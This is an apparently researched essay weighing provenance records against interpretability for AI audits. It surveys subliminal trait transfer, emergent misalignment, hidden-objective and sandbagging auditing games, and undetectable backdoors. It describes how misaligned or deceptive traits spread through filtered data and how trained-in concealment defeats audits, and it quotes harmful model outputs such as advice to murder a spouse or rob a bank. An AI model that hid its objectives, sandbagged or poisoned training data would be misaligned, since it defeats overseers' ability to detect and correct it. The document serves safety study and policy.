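The preprint *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) first described the effect. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in April 2026. In the main experiment, the researchers prompted a model, such as GPT-4.1, to love owls. This teacher then continued lists of numbers, with replies like "285, 574, 384". The researchers discarded every reply that broke a strict format, so no words remained. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining replies, without the owl prompt, and asked it in many different ways what its favourite animal was.

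The student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named that same animal or tree 12 percent of the time. This control matters because training on thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals regardless of the teacher's preference. The researchers also compared the students with the original model. They got similar results when the teacher wrote code instead of numbers.

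A more worrying version used a misaligned teacher, one that gives malicious or dangerous answers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*. Students trained on the remaining numbers still became more likely to give harmful answers. The title of Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* quotes a student model's advice to a user who had had enough of her husband.

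The researchers also had a misaligned teacher write out its reasoning on mathematics problems. They kept only the solutions that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on these solutions still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This experiment is the closest to commercial practice, because developers often train models on reasoning that other models wrote.

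Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American that she suspected the filters had missed some meaningful references to the traits. Cloud and colleagues had looked for such references by asking language models to classify the data, showing models labelled examples, and reading many of the sequences themselves, but they found no reliable way to detect the trait. The strongest evidence against Hickok's suspicion is that students based on GPT-4.1 nano picked up the trait from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher's numbers, while students based on Qwen2.5 did not. If the numbers had contained an overlooked reference to owls, the Qwen students should have learned from it too.

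Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint. According to the Nature abstract, the effect needs the same "(or behaviourally matched)" base models. A lineage record would list a shared checkpoint, which nobody could have inferred from the two models' names.

### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student's first step of training. Suppose that teacher and student both start from weights $\theta_0$, and that training has moved the teacher by a small step $d$, to $\theta_0 + d$. The student now tries to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights, so that the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. With a squared loss and a step size $\eta$, the student's first update is

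$$\Delta \approx \eta\, J^\top J d,$$

and its inner product with the teacher's step is

$$d \cdot \Delta \approx \eta\, d^\top J^\top J d = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's first step never moves it away from the teacher. The inner product is zero only if the teacher's change made no difference to its outputs on those inputs. The argument doesn't depend on what the inputs are about, so lists of numbers can work as well as essays about owls.

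A student can move towards its teacher overall without acquiring each of the teacher's traits. Suppose a model has two weights and one output, with $J = (3, 1)$ and $d = (0.2, -0.1)$. Then $Jd = 0.5$, and the student's update is proportional to $(1.5, 0.5)$. The inner product of $(1.5, 0.5)$ with $d$ is $0.3 - 0.05 = 0.25$, which is positive, so the student moves towards the teacher overall. But the student's second weight has gone up while the teacher's went down, so a trait that depended only on that weight would get weaker.

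The theorem says something about a particular trait if the teacher got $d$ from one small gradient step on that trait. Let $g$ be the gradient of a loss that is low when a model has the trait, so that $d = -\varepsilon g$ for some small $\varepsilon$. The student's first update then changes this loss by about

$$g \cdot \Delta \approx -\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \leq 0,$$

so the student can only move towards the trait or stay where it is.

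If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs includes everything else that differs between them, and the theorem no longer guarantees transfer. It doesn't rule out transfer in that case, either.

Real training also departs from these assumptions. A student takes many steps, and it usually learns from sampled text instead of the teacher's exact outputs. The researchers only prompted the owl teacher and did not change its weights, so the theorem covers that case only to the extent that a prompt acts like a small change to the weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation along these lines, in which a prompt shifts the model's activations in a certain direction and the student learns to reproduce the shift. Students did not pick up a trait from the data when researchers could not induce it by adding the direction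 to the model's activations, as with a love of raccoons or giraffes.

### What happens after the first step

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher's change, because each update starts from new weights, where the derivatives differ.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) describes an experiment with small networks that classify handwritten digits. Each network had ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. One network, the teacher, learned to recognise digits. A second, the student, had the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to copy the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never trained on a digit or a label, yet on average it classified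 55 percent of real digits correctly, compared with about 10 percent for guessing.

Across 100 runs, the student's training pushed it towards recognising digits on about 78 percent of steps. The push was tiny. The average cosine similarity between the training gradient and the gradient for recognising digits was 0.0075, an angle of about 89.6 degrees, where 90 would mean no relation. When Kitkana and Arora removed this component from each step, accuracy fell to 10 percent, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. So in this network, a small but persistent push caused the transfer. A published defence that keeps the student close to its original behaviour early in training slowed the transfer, but the student still reached 49 percent accuracy.

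Zhang and Chen found limits to the effect in similar toy models. As the teacher moved further from the shared starting point, the student first learned more from it and then less. In another test, they took networks that had learned to classify both digits and clothing, trained the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals, and then trained the student to copy only the teacher's answers about digits. Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion, but a narrow network of a simpler design passed on about 41 percent. Shared starting weights are therefore a reason to test a student for its teacher's faults, but they aren't enough to predict how severe those faults will be in the student.

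### Using lineage to decide where to look

If researchers discover a fault in a popular teacher model, they can use provenance records to list the models trained on its outputs. The experiments suggest starting with those that share its base model, because a hidden signal is most likely to have affected them.

The invented French company's record would not be quite detailed enough for this, because it names T, the Chinese teacher model, but omits T's own ancestry. If T's maker trained it from scratch, the number-sequence results suggest that little would pass invisibly from T into a model built on the American base. But if T was itself a fine-tune of that American base, the French model would be one of the first to check. A teacher's entry should therefore link to a record of the teacher's own base model.

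In 2025, Alex Cloud told IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* that, because of the shared-base condition, developers need to worry about the effect only in "a limited number of settings". But one of those settings is very common, because developers use their current models to write and grade training data for the next ones. The Nature paper, as quoted by Live Science, warns that a model that is misaligned at any point in development could pass the misalignment on to later versions. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the paper for Nature, raised the possibility that someone could deliberately publish useful-looking data from a model with a malicious goal, which could affect anyone who trained the same base model on it. A buyer who knew which model wrote the data and what that model was based on would at least have a reason to be careful.

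A favourite animal is a very simple trait, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Nature Asia. *Beyond Owls* (2026) goes further by testing a skill. Researchers fine-tuned a teacher to count the letters in words, then had it answer ordinary instructions. A student with the same base, trained on those answers, improved at letter counting by 16.8 percentage points. In a second version of the experiment, the gain was 32.5 points. A control student trained on the original model's answers did not improve.

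Students can also acquire traits that are similar but not identical to the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that preferences for related things tend to rise together, where animals are related by biology and habitat, cities by region and colours by hue. An investigator who tested a student only for the exact fault found in its teacher could miss a closely related one.

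### Transfer between model families

The case for using lineage as a guide depends on how little bias passes from teacher to student when their base models differ. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that none should. On this account, a student can acquire the teacher's bias from a pattern of numbers only if its network links the two in the same way as the teacher's, which requires the same starting weights.

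Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this on the Pythia and OLMo research models, varying the starting weights, data order, training corpus, size and design. They found some transfer through number sequences in every condition, so none of these has to match, but transfer between different models was much weaker. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students ended up with a stronger preference for the chosen animal than any control student had. When the two models had different starting weights and data order, 19 percent did, still far more than chance would explain. Among the students that beat every control, the median gain was 35.3 percentage points when the models were the same and 0.8 when they differed.

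The percentages come from trying a wide range of training settings, so they aren't estimates of how often transfer happens in industry. Most of the detailed experiments used models with 160 million parameters, and some of the strongest transfers between Pythia models came after training so long that it damaged the student models' language ability. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) also found only weak transfer across base models.

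Among OLMo models, those that shared a training corpus but not starting weights transferred slightly more than those that shared starting weights but not a corpus. So a record of where the pretraining data came from, as well as a record of base models, may help predict hidden transfer.

A bad provenance record also nearly ruined the experiment. Pythia's makers had released some models as having different starting weights when the weights were actually the same, so Tang and colleagues had to train replacements. This error was separate from the mislabelling of pythia-2.8b-deduped, and both involved a model family with unusually thorough public documentation.

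The shared-base rule predicted transfer less well when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. In this form of distillation, the student writes some text and the teacher supplies its probability for every possible next token. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and in 13 of the 30, the teacher built on a different base had more effect than one built on the student's own. Much of the signal was visible in the probabilities, though, because the teacher gave words for bears a higher probability. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the calculation, transfer dropped sharply, and almost none remained from the 160-million-parameter Pythia to the 410-million-parameter one. Someone who read only the training text would have missed the signal, since the text never mentioned bears. A provenance record should therefore state whether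 a student learned from its teacher's text or from its probabilities.

Ordinary prose can also carry a preference from one model family to another. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes a Gemma teacher that favoured a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while answering unrelated questions. Its answers passed the preference to Qwen and OLMo students about as well as to Gemma students, even after heavy filtering. The researchers concede that this is not strictly subliminal, because the text keeps faint associations with the favoured subject. When a commenter gave the data to Claude Opus 4.5, it identified the United Kingdom and New York City as targets but missed Catholicism and Ronald Reagan. When the target was Stalin, some students favoured Lenin even more.

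| What the student learned from | Same base model | Different base models |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, GPT-4.1 nano as teacher (Cloud and colleagues) | Preference transferred | No reliable transfer to Qwen2.5 |
| Numbers, Pythia models (Tang and colleagues) | 97% of students beat every control | 19%, with different starting weights and data order |
| Numbers, between Pythia and OLMo (Tang and colleagues) | Does not apply | 14% |
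| Teacher's probabilities (Tang and colleagues) | Preference transferred | Transferred in 26 of 30 pairings |
| Filtered prose (*Subliminal Learning Across Models*) | Preference transferred | Transferred about as well |

A careful reader has a chance of finding a signal that any model can learn from, because such a signal probably has some meaning. If a signal works mainly within one model family, it may be invisible to every reader, but lineage narrows down the models it could affect. The number sequences that crossed between Pythia and OLMo are an exception, since they worked across families, though weakly, without any obvious meaning. A regulator can therefore use lineage to decide which models to test first, but it would be a mistake to exempt a student from testing because its teacher had a different base.

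Scrambling the data does not reliably remove the signal either. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed most of it. But Tang and colleagues drew numbers at random, matching only how often each one had appeared at the start of the teacher's replies, and these random numbers still preserved 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Recording that the data was shuffled would therefore not establish that it was safe.

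### What a list of teachers leaves out

Data that is harmless to one student model can greatly change another. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained with full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time. A student that trained only the smallest possible adapter did so 87 percent of the time. The adapter made the side effect much stronger, although people often expect adapters to limit side effects because they restrict how much the model can change. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

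This is a problem for anyone certifying a dataset. The French company could train a test model on its 38,000 programming solutions, find nothing wrong, and then get a different result after switching to an adapter or adding more data. Feng and colleagues recommend that audits of synthetic data consider how developers will use it. Auditors could do that only if the record included the training method and settings.

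A model can also pass on a bias by choosing data that it did not write. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, a model that preferred owls selected examples from an existing collection, and a student model trained on those examples came to prefer owls too. A record that listed only the models that generated synthetic data, as the European template's synthetic-data section does, would omit the model that selected the examples.

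*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, a preliminary note by Long and Paulo (2026), reports a similar effect without a teacher. They changed a model's favourite animal by choosing which random numbers it learned from. The developer of such a model could truthfully list no teachers, and only the training code would show what had happened.

A trait can even pass from a component to the system that uses it. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used a student language model that had learned to favour an animal by training on number sequences. They made it the part of an image generator that processes the user's request, and the generator then drew that animal more often. To trace this preference back to the number sequences, an investigator would need the generator's maker to list the language model in an AI bill of materials,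 and the language model's record to name its teacher.

Knowing how a teacher model acquired a trait can also help predict how much of it will pass to its students. Tang and colleagues trained teachers to prefer bears using specially written documents. When the statements about bears were moved from the end of each document to the beginning, the teachers still preferred bears about as strongly, but their students picked up much less of the preference. Two teachers could therefore get the same score on a behavioural test but have quite different effects on the models trained from them.

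### Origins as part of a safety evaluation

The Nature paper concludes that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data and the processes used to create them", in addition to behaviour. This is a cautious recommendation to evaluators rather than a draft law, and it doesn't specify who should keep the records, who may see them, or what should happen to a developer who lies. The paper is still one of the best scientific arguments for provenance rules, because it gives a reason to ask about teacher models that is unrelated to trade or intellectual property.

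The case for provenance is compatible with examining a model's internals. According to Nature Asia, the researchers also called for more rigorous tests, such as monitoring a model's internal mechanisms. The experiments show that reading the data can fail to reveal a trait, and a behavioural test can miss one that nobody thought to test for, but the trait may still have left a mark on the weights. Amjith and colleagues developed a method that examines the weights of a single trained model. It identified the hidden trait of nearly every student they tried, including traits that never appeared in the generated images. If methods like this work for dangerous traits as well as for favourite animals, an investigator might find such a trait in a student without knowing which model was its teacher.

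A record of teachers also has an important weakness, because it points to a fault only after somebody has found one in the teacher. If nobody knows that a teacher is misaligned, a complete and accurate record of its students looks ordinary. The record becomes valuable once someone discovers the problem, much as a car maker's parts records do when a brake supplier reports a defect.

### Behaviour that no test could find

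Inspection may be unable to detect some implanted behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer of certain models can plant behaviour that is computationally infeasible to detect, even with full access to the weights and training data. The result concerns what a skilled attacker could do, and doesn't show that ordinary faults or the traits in the experiments above are undetectable.

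Someone who planted behaviour of this kind could leave it out of the training record, so provenance would not reveal it directly. The record would still identify who trained the model and who could have altered it later. If one of them turned out to be dishonest, other companies could find and stop using every model built on the file without first detecting the behaviour.

Verifying all of the training, including its random choices, would leave the trainer far fewer opportunities to plant anything, but this is not yet possible for a frontier model. For a small fine-tune, a buyer could repeat the training with a random seed it chose itself and use the resulting model instead of the supplier's. This would not remove anything hidden in the base model or the data.

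## What can inspection reveal that a model's history cannot?

Even with a complete training record, nobody can reliably predict how the finished model will behave. The clearest case is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on subjects those examples don't cover.

### Insecure code and bank robbery

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and Nature published their paper in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that contained a security hole the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards the model gave malicious advice and acted deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the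 user had requested for teaching purposes.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on any of these sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the matching correct answers did not. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to catch by reading the data, had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

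Most of a misaligned model's answers can look normal. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on three models fine-tuned on narrow medical, financial and sports data. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 percent of the time.

An accurate record of the original experiment would have named GPT-4o as the base model and listed 6,000 programming examples. A careful reader of the examples might have found the security holes and expected more insecure code, but not advice about crime. Prediction is even harder with the teaching experiment, because "insecure code, 6,000 examples" accurately describes both its dataset and the original one, but only the original dataset produced a malicious model.

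Even the full text of the training data isn't enough to predict the outcome. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only 2 of 12 open-source models showed it consistently when they repeated the training. Larger models were more susceptible. The misalignment appeared only after the model had nearly mastered the narrow task, so a developer could often avoid it by stopping early. A record of the model's size and length of training would therefore support a better guess than a list of datasets.

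Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is predictable. They ran the training data and a set of test prompts through the base model and compared the activations. The closer a prompt's activations were to the training data's average, the worse the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and "evilness". *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) similarly found that activations from before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well the model would later behave on particular questions. Both methods require access to the base model's internals, and Li and colleagues' method also requires the training data. Their correlation also ranks prompts within one fine-tuned model, so it shows where that model's answers are likely to be worst, but not whether a given fine-tune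 will go wrong at all.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

To look for such a change inside a model, researchers need some way to read its activations. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that researchers at Anthropic, the company he heads, found that a few of these numbers each stood for one concept, but that most were an "incoherent pastiche" of unrelated words and concepts. Models represent more concepts than they have numbers, which researchers call superposition. Each concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers, and the directions overlap.

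A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that tries to separate them. In a common version, it turns an activation vector $h$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ to reduce

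$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i .$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. The columns of $W_d$ are the features' directions. Their length is normally fixed because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking $f$ and enlarging $W_d$, without using fewer features.

Suppose, for example, that each activation has only two numbers, and there are three features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$ and $d_3 = (-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2})$. The three directions add up to zero, so the activation $(1, 0)$ equals both $d_1$ and $2d_1 + d_2 + d_3$. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the strengths sum to 1 in the first and 4 in the second, so the penalty makes training favour the first, in which only one concept is active.

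The autoencoder doesn't name its features. Researchers, or another language model, read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. They can then test the guess by steering, which means adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations as the model runs:

$$h' = h + s\,d_i .$$

If a feature's label is right, strengthening the feature should change the model's behaviour to match. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models, the model began bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

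Wang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations. They ran the original model and the misaligned fine-tuned models on 44 test prompts, a comparison known as model diffing, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most. By steering the models with these features, they narrowed the list to ten that strongly controlled misalignment. One of the ten, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, responded most to speech by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed the bad behaviour in the fine-tuned models.

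One suggested explanation is that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, including villains. A villain is more likely to write sabotaged code, so strengthening the villain character lowers the loss on the insecure code examples, and this also strengthens the villain's other behaviour.

The experiment most relevant to provenance used 6,000 training examples that mixed good and bad data. The model became measurably misaligned when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, or 75 percent of the code. But the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5 percent, or 300 bad examples, when the model still scored zero on the behavioural tests. An accurate record would have described a dataset that was 95 percent sound, and the model would have passed a standard test. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming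 tasks. That model also scored zero on the main test, although it was more deceptive on other tests.

This is among the best evidence that inspection can find a fault that the training record and the usual tests would miss. But the researchers chose the feature because it tracked a misbehaviour they had already measured. When they ranked features without using the test prompts, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but they had no equivalent way to establish which of the hundred caused harm. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) describes a similar search, in which researchers chose features by hand and favoured those with labels that mentioned things like deception, toxic content or mockery. This method could easily miss a dangerous feature with an innocuous label.

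Researchers also disagree about what the features explain. Li and colleagues found no general misalignment direction that carried over between models, and they argue that emergent misalignment differs fundamentally from a change of persona. Other work has found that separately fine-tuned models converge on a shared direction. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) identifies three rival explanations, based on a hidden persona, the intent implied by the data, and the training process, and leaves the question open. The features can be useful as warnings before anyone understands why they work, but until then it is hard to know which models they will fail on.

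### The hidden-objective experiment

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a problem in a model without being told what it was. Their paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, describes a version of Claude that they trained to give answers that reward models would score highly, even when this went against what users wanted. Reward models are the software that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

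The researchers made up 52 biases for reward models to have, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They first had the model read invented documents about the biases, then trained it to exploit them, and finally trained it not to admit this under questioning. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated these three stages with a Llama model. Both studies left five biases out of the second stage. The Llama model exploited those five as well, so it had apparently learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

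Four teams then investigated the Claude model without being told the objective. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, the three teams that had the weights and a sample of the training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface and failed despite extensive efforts.

People often cite this as a success for interpretability, and it partly was. Researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features linked to the model's hidden objective that were active even on innocuous questions. Amodei writes that "some" of the successful teams made productive use of interpretability tools, which implies that there were other ways to win. One was to make the model write the user's next message. It had learned to conceal the objective when writing as the assistant, but not when writing as the user, and Marks told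 VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "just totally spill the beans". This technique doesn't require reading activations, but it requires control over the raw text that the model receives, which a chat service may not give its customers.

The result can't show how much the weights contributed and how much the data did, because every team had both or neither. Separating their effects would have required a team with only the weights and a team with only the data, preferably several of each.

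Even the interpretability work mixed evidence from inspection with evidence from the model's history. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues mention that the original autoencoder had been trained on the invented documents. An outside auditor with the weights but no data could not have built the same tool. For the replication, they used a standard autoencoder made for the ordinary Llama model and found one feature that fired wherever the model exploited a bias, such as by adding needless decimal places or recommending a film. The feature also fired on chemistry and other technical text, and they were unsure whether finding it would have led an auditor to the objective.

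Anthropic later gave the task to AI agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. A single agent solved it 13 percent of the time, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 percent. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that interpretability and a search of the training data by meaning were both "key to winning". So in this case the auditors did best when they used both the model's history and its internals. The data search probably looks stronger here than it would in practice, though, because the training data included documents that openly described the biases, and such documents wouldn't exist for a fault that arose by accident.

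### Larger tests

One hidden objective is a small sample, but *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) covers 14 hidden behaviours, each given to four Llama models for a total of 56. The behaviours included flattery, making up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from documents describing it. Each model was then trained not to confess, using one of two methods. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any of them was right.

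| Tool added to ordinary chat | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent asks questions | 35.5% |
| Assisted text completion | A helper model writes many openings, which the audited model continues as plain text | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The audited model writes many possible user messages | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | A helper model writes the first words of many replies | 51.6% |
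| Honesty steering | The tool adds a direction meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't read the model's internals. Across the five tools that do, success rose from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on the easiest group of models. But on the half of the models trained more strongly against confessing, these five tools did slightly worse on average than plain chat. Honesty steering did badly because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false confessions.

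In one case, sparse autoencoders helped the agent identify a model that was hostile to AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts. After the autoencoder showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, the agent asked about those subjects and succeeded 8 times. But with assisted text completion, it succeeded 15 times. In another case, an autoencoder found features for the format of programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, and the agent still failed to guess the behaviour. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from the agent, and a skilled researcher or a more capable agent might get more from the same features.

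AuditBench can't show whether a model's internals or its history helps auditors more, because none of the tools searched the training data. It does show that an auditor would want to know how a developer trained a model. Average success was 51.3 percent on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and less strongly trained not to confess, and 22.2 percent on the hardest, which were trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess. A clean audit therefore means much less for a model like those in the hardest group, and an outsider could identify such a model only from its training record.

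In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a harder game at the UK's AI Security Institute. Auditors had to say which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests. They classified one model correctly, and two after a second phase in which they could also train the models. Probes on the activations did better than reading transcripts, but they raised false alarms, and the auditors found it hard to judge when to trust the probes. Unlike most of these experiments, the game included models that weren't underperforming on purpose, which is closer to a regulator's situation. The AuditBench agent always had to name ten possible behaviours, so its scores don't measure how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model.

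Developers already use such audits before release. Anthropic's agents helped audit Claude Opus 4 in 2025, although the agent whose findings appeared in the published assessment held hundreds of conversations with the model rather than examining its internals. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the company's audit process on five models. A person working with an automated agent identified the three that were sabotaging Anthropic and cleared the other two. The saboteurs weren't trained to conceal what they were doing, so this result is reassuring only about a model that isn't trying to hide.

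### How reliable could inspection become?

Amodei makes the best-known case for relying on interpretability. He most wants to find deception, and he compares testing for it through conversation to asking suspected terrorists whether they are terrorists. He wants "a true 'MRI for AI'", a scan that would probably reveal a wide range of faults, and in 2025 he bet that the field would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. That date is now close, and no result described here comes near the goal. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might have a billion concepts or more. By that estimate, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of them.

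He also thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, since it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose how they test models, including any use of interpretability.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, once agreed that interpretability was the realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but changed his mind. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he accepts that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour. However, he argues that people who dismiss behavioural tests for this reason tend to overlook equally deep problems with interpretability. Autoencoders reconstruct activations imperfectly, and superposition makes every label uncertain. Above all, auditors would need to prove that a model is not deceptive. If they find no sign of deception, they may have missed it, and nobody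 knows whether they would need to understand 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent to rule it out.

One commenter on the post wrote that anyone who understood 99.9 percent of a model could run that part alone and leave out whatever was hidden in the rest. Another replied that, as far as he knew, existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 percent of even the tiny parts of models they address. A third comment better supports Amodei's side. Companies put great effort into training a commercial chatbot's outputs to seem friendly, and much less into how its activations look. Internals could therefore be more trustworthy, relative to outputs, in real products than in laboratory models. This is plausible, but it would no longer hold if developers began training models to look good under inspection.

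Nanda doesn't want to abandon interpretability, because an unreliable method can still be valuable if it fails on different models from the other methods. If $A$ is the event that behavioural tests miss a fault and $B$ the event that inspection misses it, then

$$P(A \cap B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

Suppose tests miss 40 percent of faults and inspection misses 60 percent. If the misses are independent, 24 percent of faults escape both. If inspection misses everything the tests miss, 40 percent escape both, and inspection adds nothing to the tests. Studies usually report how often each tool works, but to show what inspection adds, they also need to report how often the two miss the same faults.

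By December 2025, Nanda's team had given up on completely reverse-engineering models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's study of whether Claude Sonnet could tell when it was being tested, in which simple steering worked better than more complex methods. Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple, boring and effective.

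The two men agree more than their titles suggest. Both want more interpretability research and expect to combine it with other methods, and Nanda admits that he can't predict what large numbers of automated researchers might achieve. They mainly disagree about whether inspection will ever be reliable enough to justify trusting a very powerful model. Few people in the field think it is now. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists the field's unsolved problems. Nanda, several Anthropic researchers and Stephen Casper all co-wrote it. Casper had argued a year earlier that auditors need white-box access, though he called the available methods imperfect.

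### Facts that are not in the weights

For a regulator, Nanda's point about proving a negative has a practical side. Suppose that 10 percent of models have a certain kind of hidden fault, and that an audit catches 58 percent of those, the best overall rate in AuditBench, and never accuses an innocent model. The chance that a model has the fault after passing is

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.42}{0.1 \times 0.42 + 0.9} \approx 4.5\%.$$

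At the 22.2 percent detection rate for the hardest models, a model that passes the audit still has about an 8 percent chance of having a fault, hardly better than before the audit. A pass is therefore weak evidence unless the auditors know their detection rate for models of that kind. The real rate is uncertain because researchers can measure it only on faults they planted themselves.

Even perfect inspection would leave some questions about a model unanswered. An auditor might find that a model can recite a novel, which is good evidence that it trained on the text. But a licensed copy and a pirated copy with the same words would produce identical weights in otherwise identical training runs, so the auditor would need contracts and receipts to tell whether the developer had permission. Auditors would also need records for personal data, because the law may depend on what people consented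 to and when.

The weights also don't reliably identify who made the model. Comparing them with another model's weights can show that the two models are related, but only outside records can show which company trained which one. Asking the model can't replace those records. AuditBench trained all of its Llama models to play "PRISM-4 from Nexus Research", a model and a company that don't exist. An auditor who examined the activations might correctly find that the model represents itself as PRISM-4, but that wouldn't help the auditor work out who built it.

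## Do provenance rules complement interpretability or replace it?

Provenance records make inspecting the model unnecessary for a few questions, such as whether a developer had permission to use a book. For hidden faults, records and inspection are each weak evidence alone, and many of the best methods need both. Some people think regulators should demand records now and leave inspection to researchers, because regulators have limited money and staff.

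### The case for relying on records

No existing tool can show that a model is free of hidden faults, so no company could comply with a law that required such proof. But a company can name its base model today. It can also tell a regulator which datasets and teacher models it used without handing over its weights, which would be very valuable to a thief. If researchers find a fault in a teacher model, anyone with good records can list its students in minutes, whereas inspecting thousands of fine-tuned models one by one would take experts who are in short supply.

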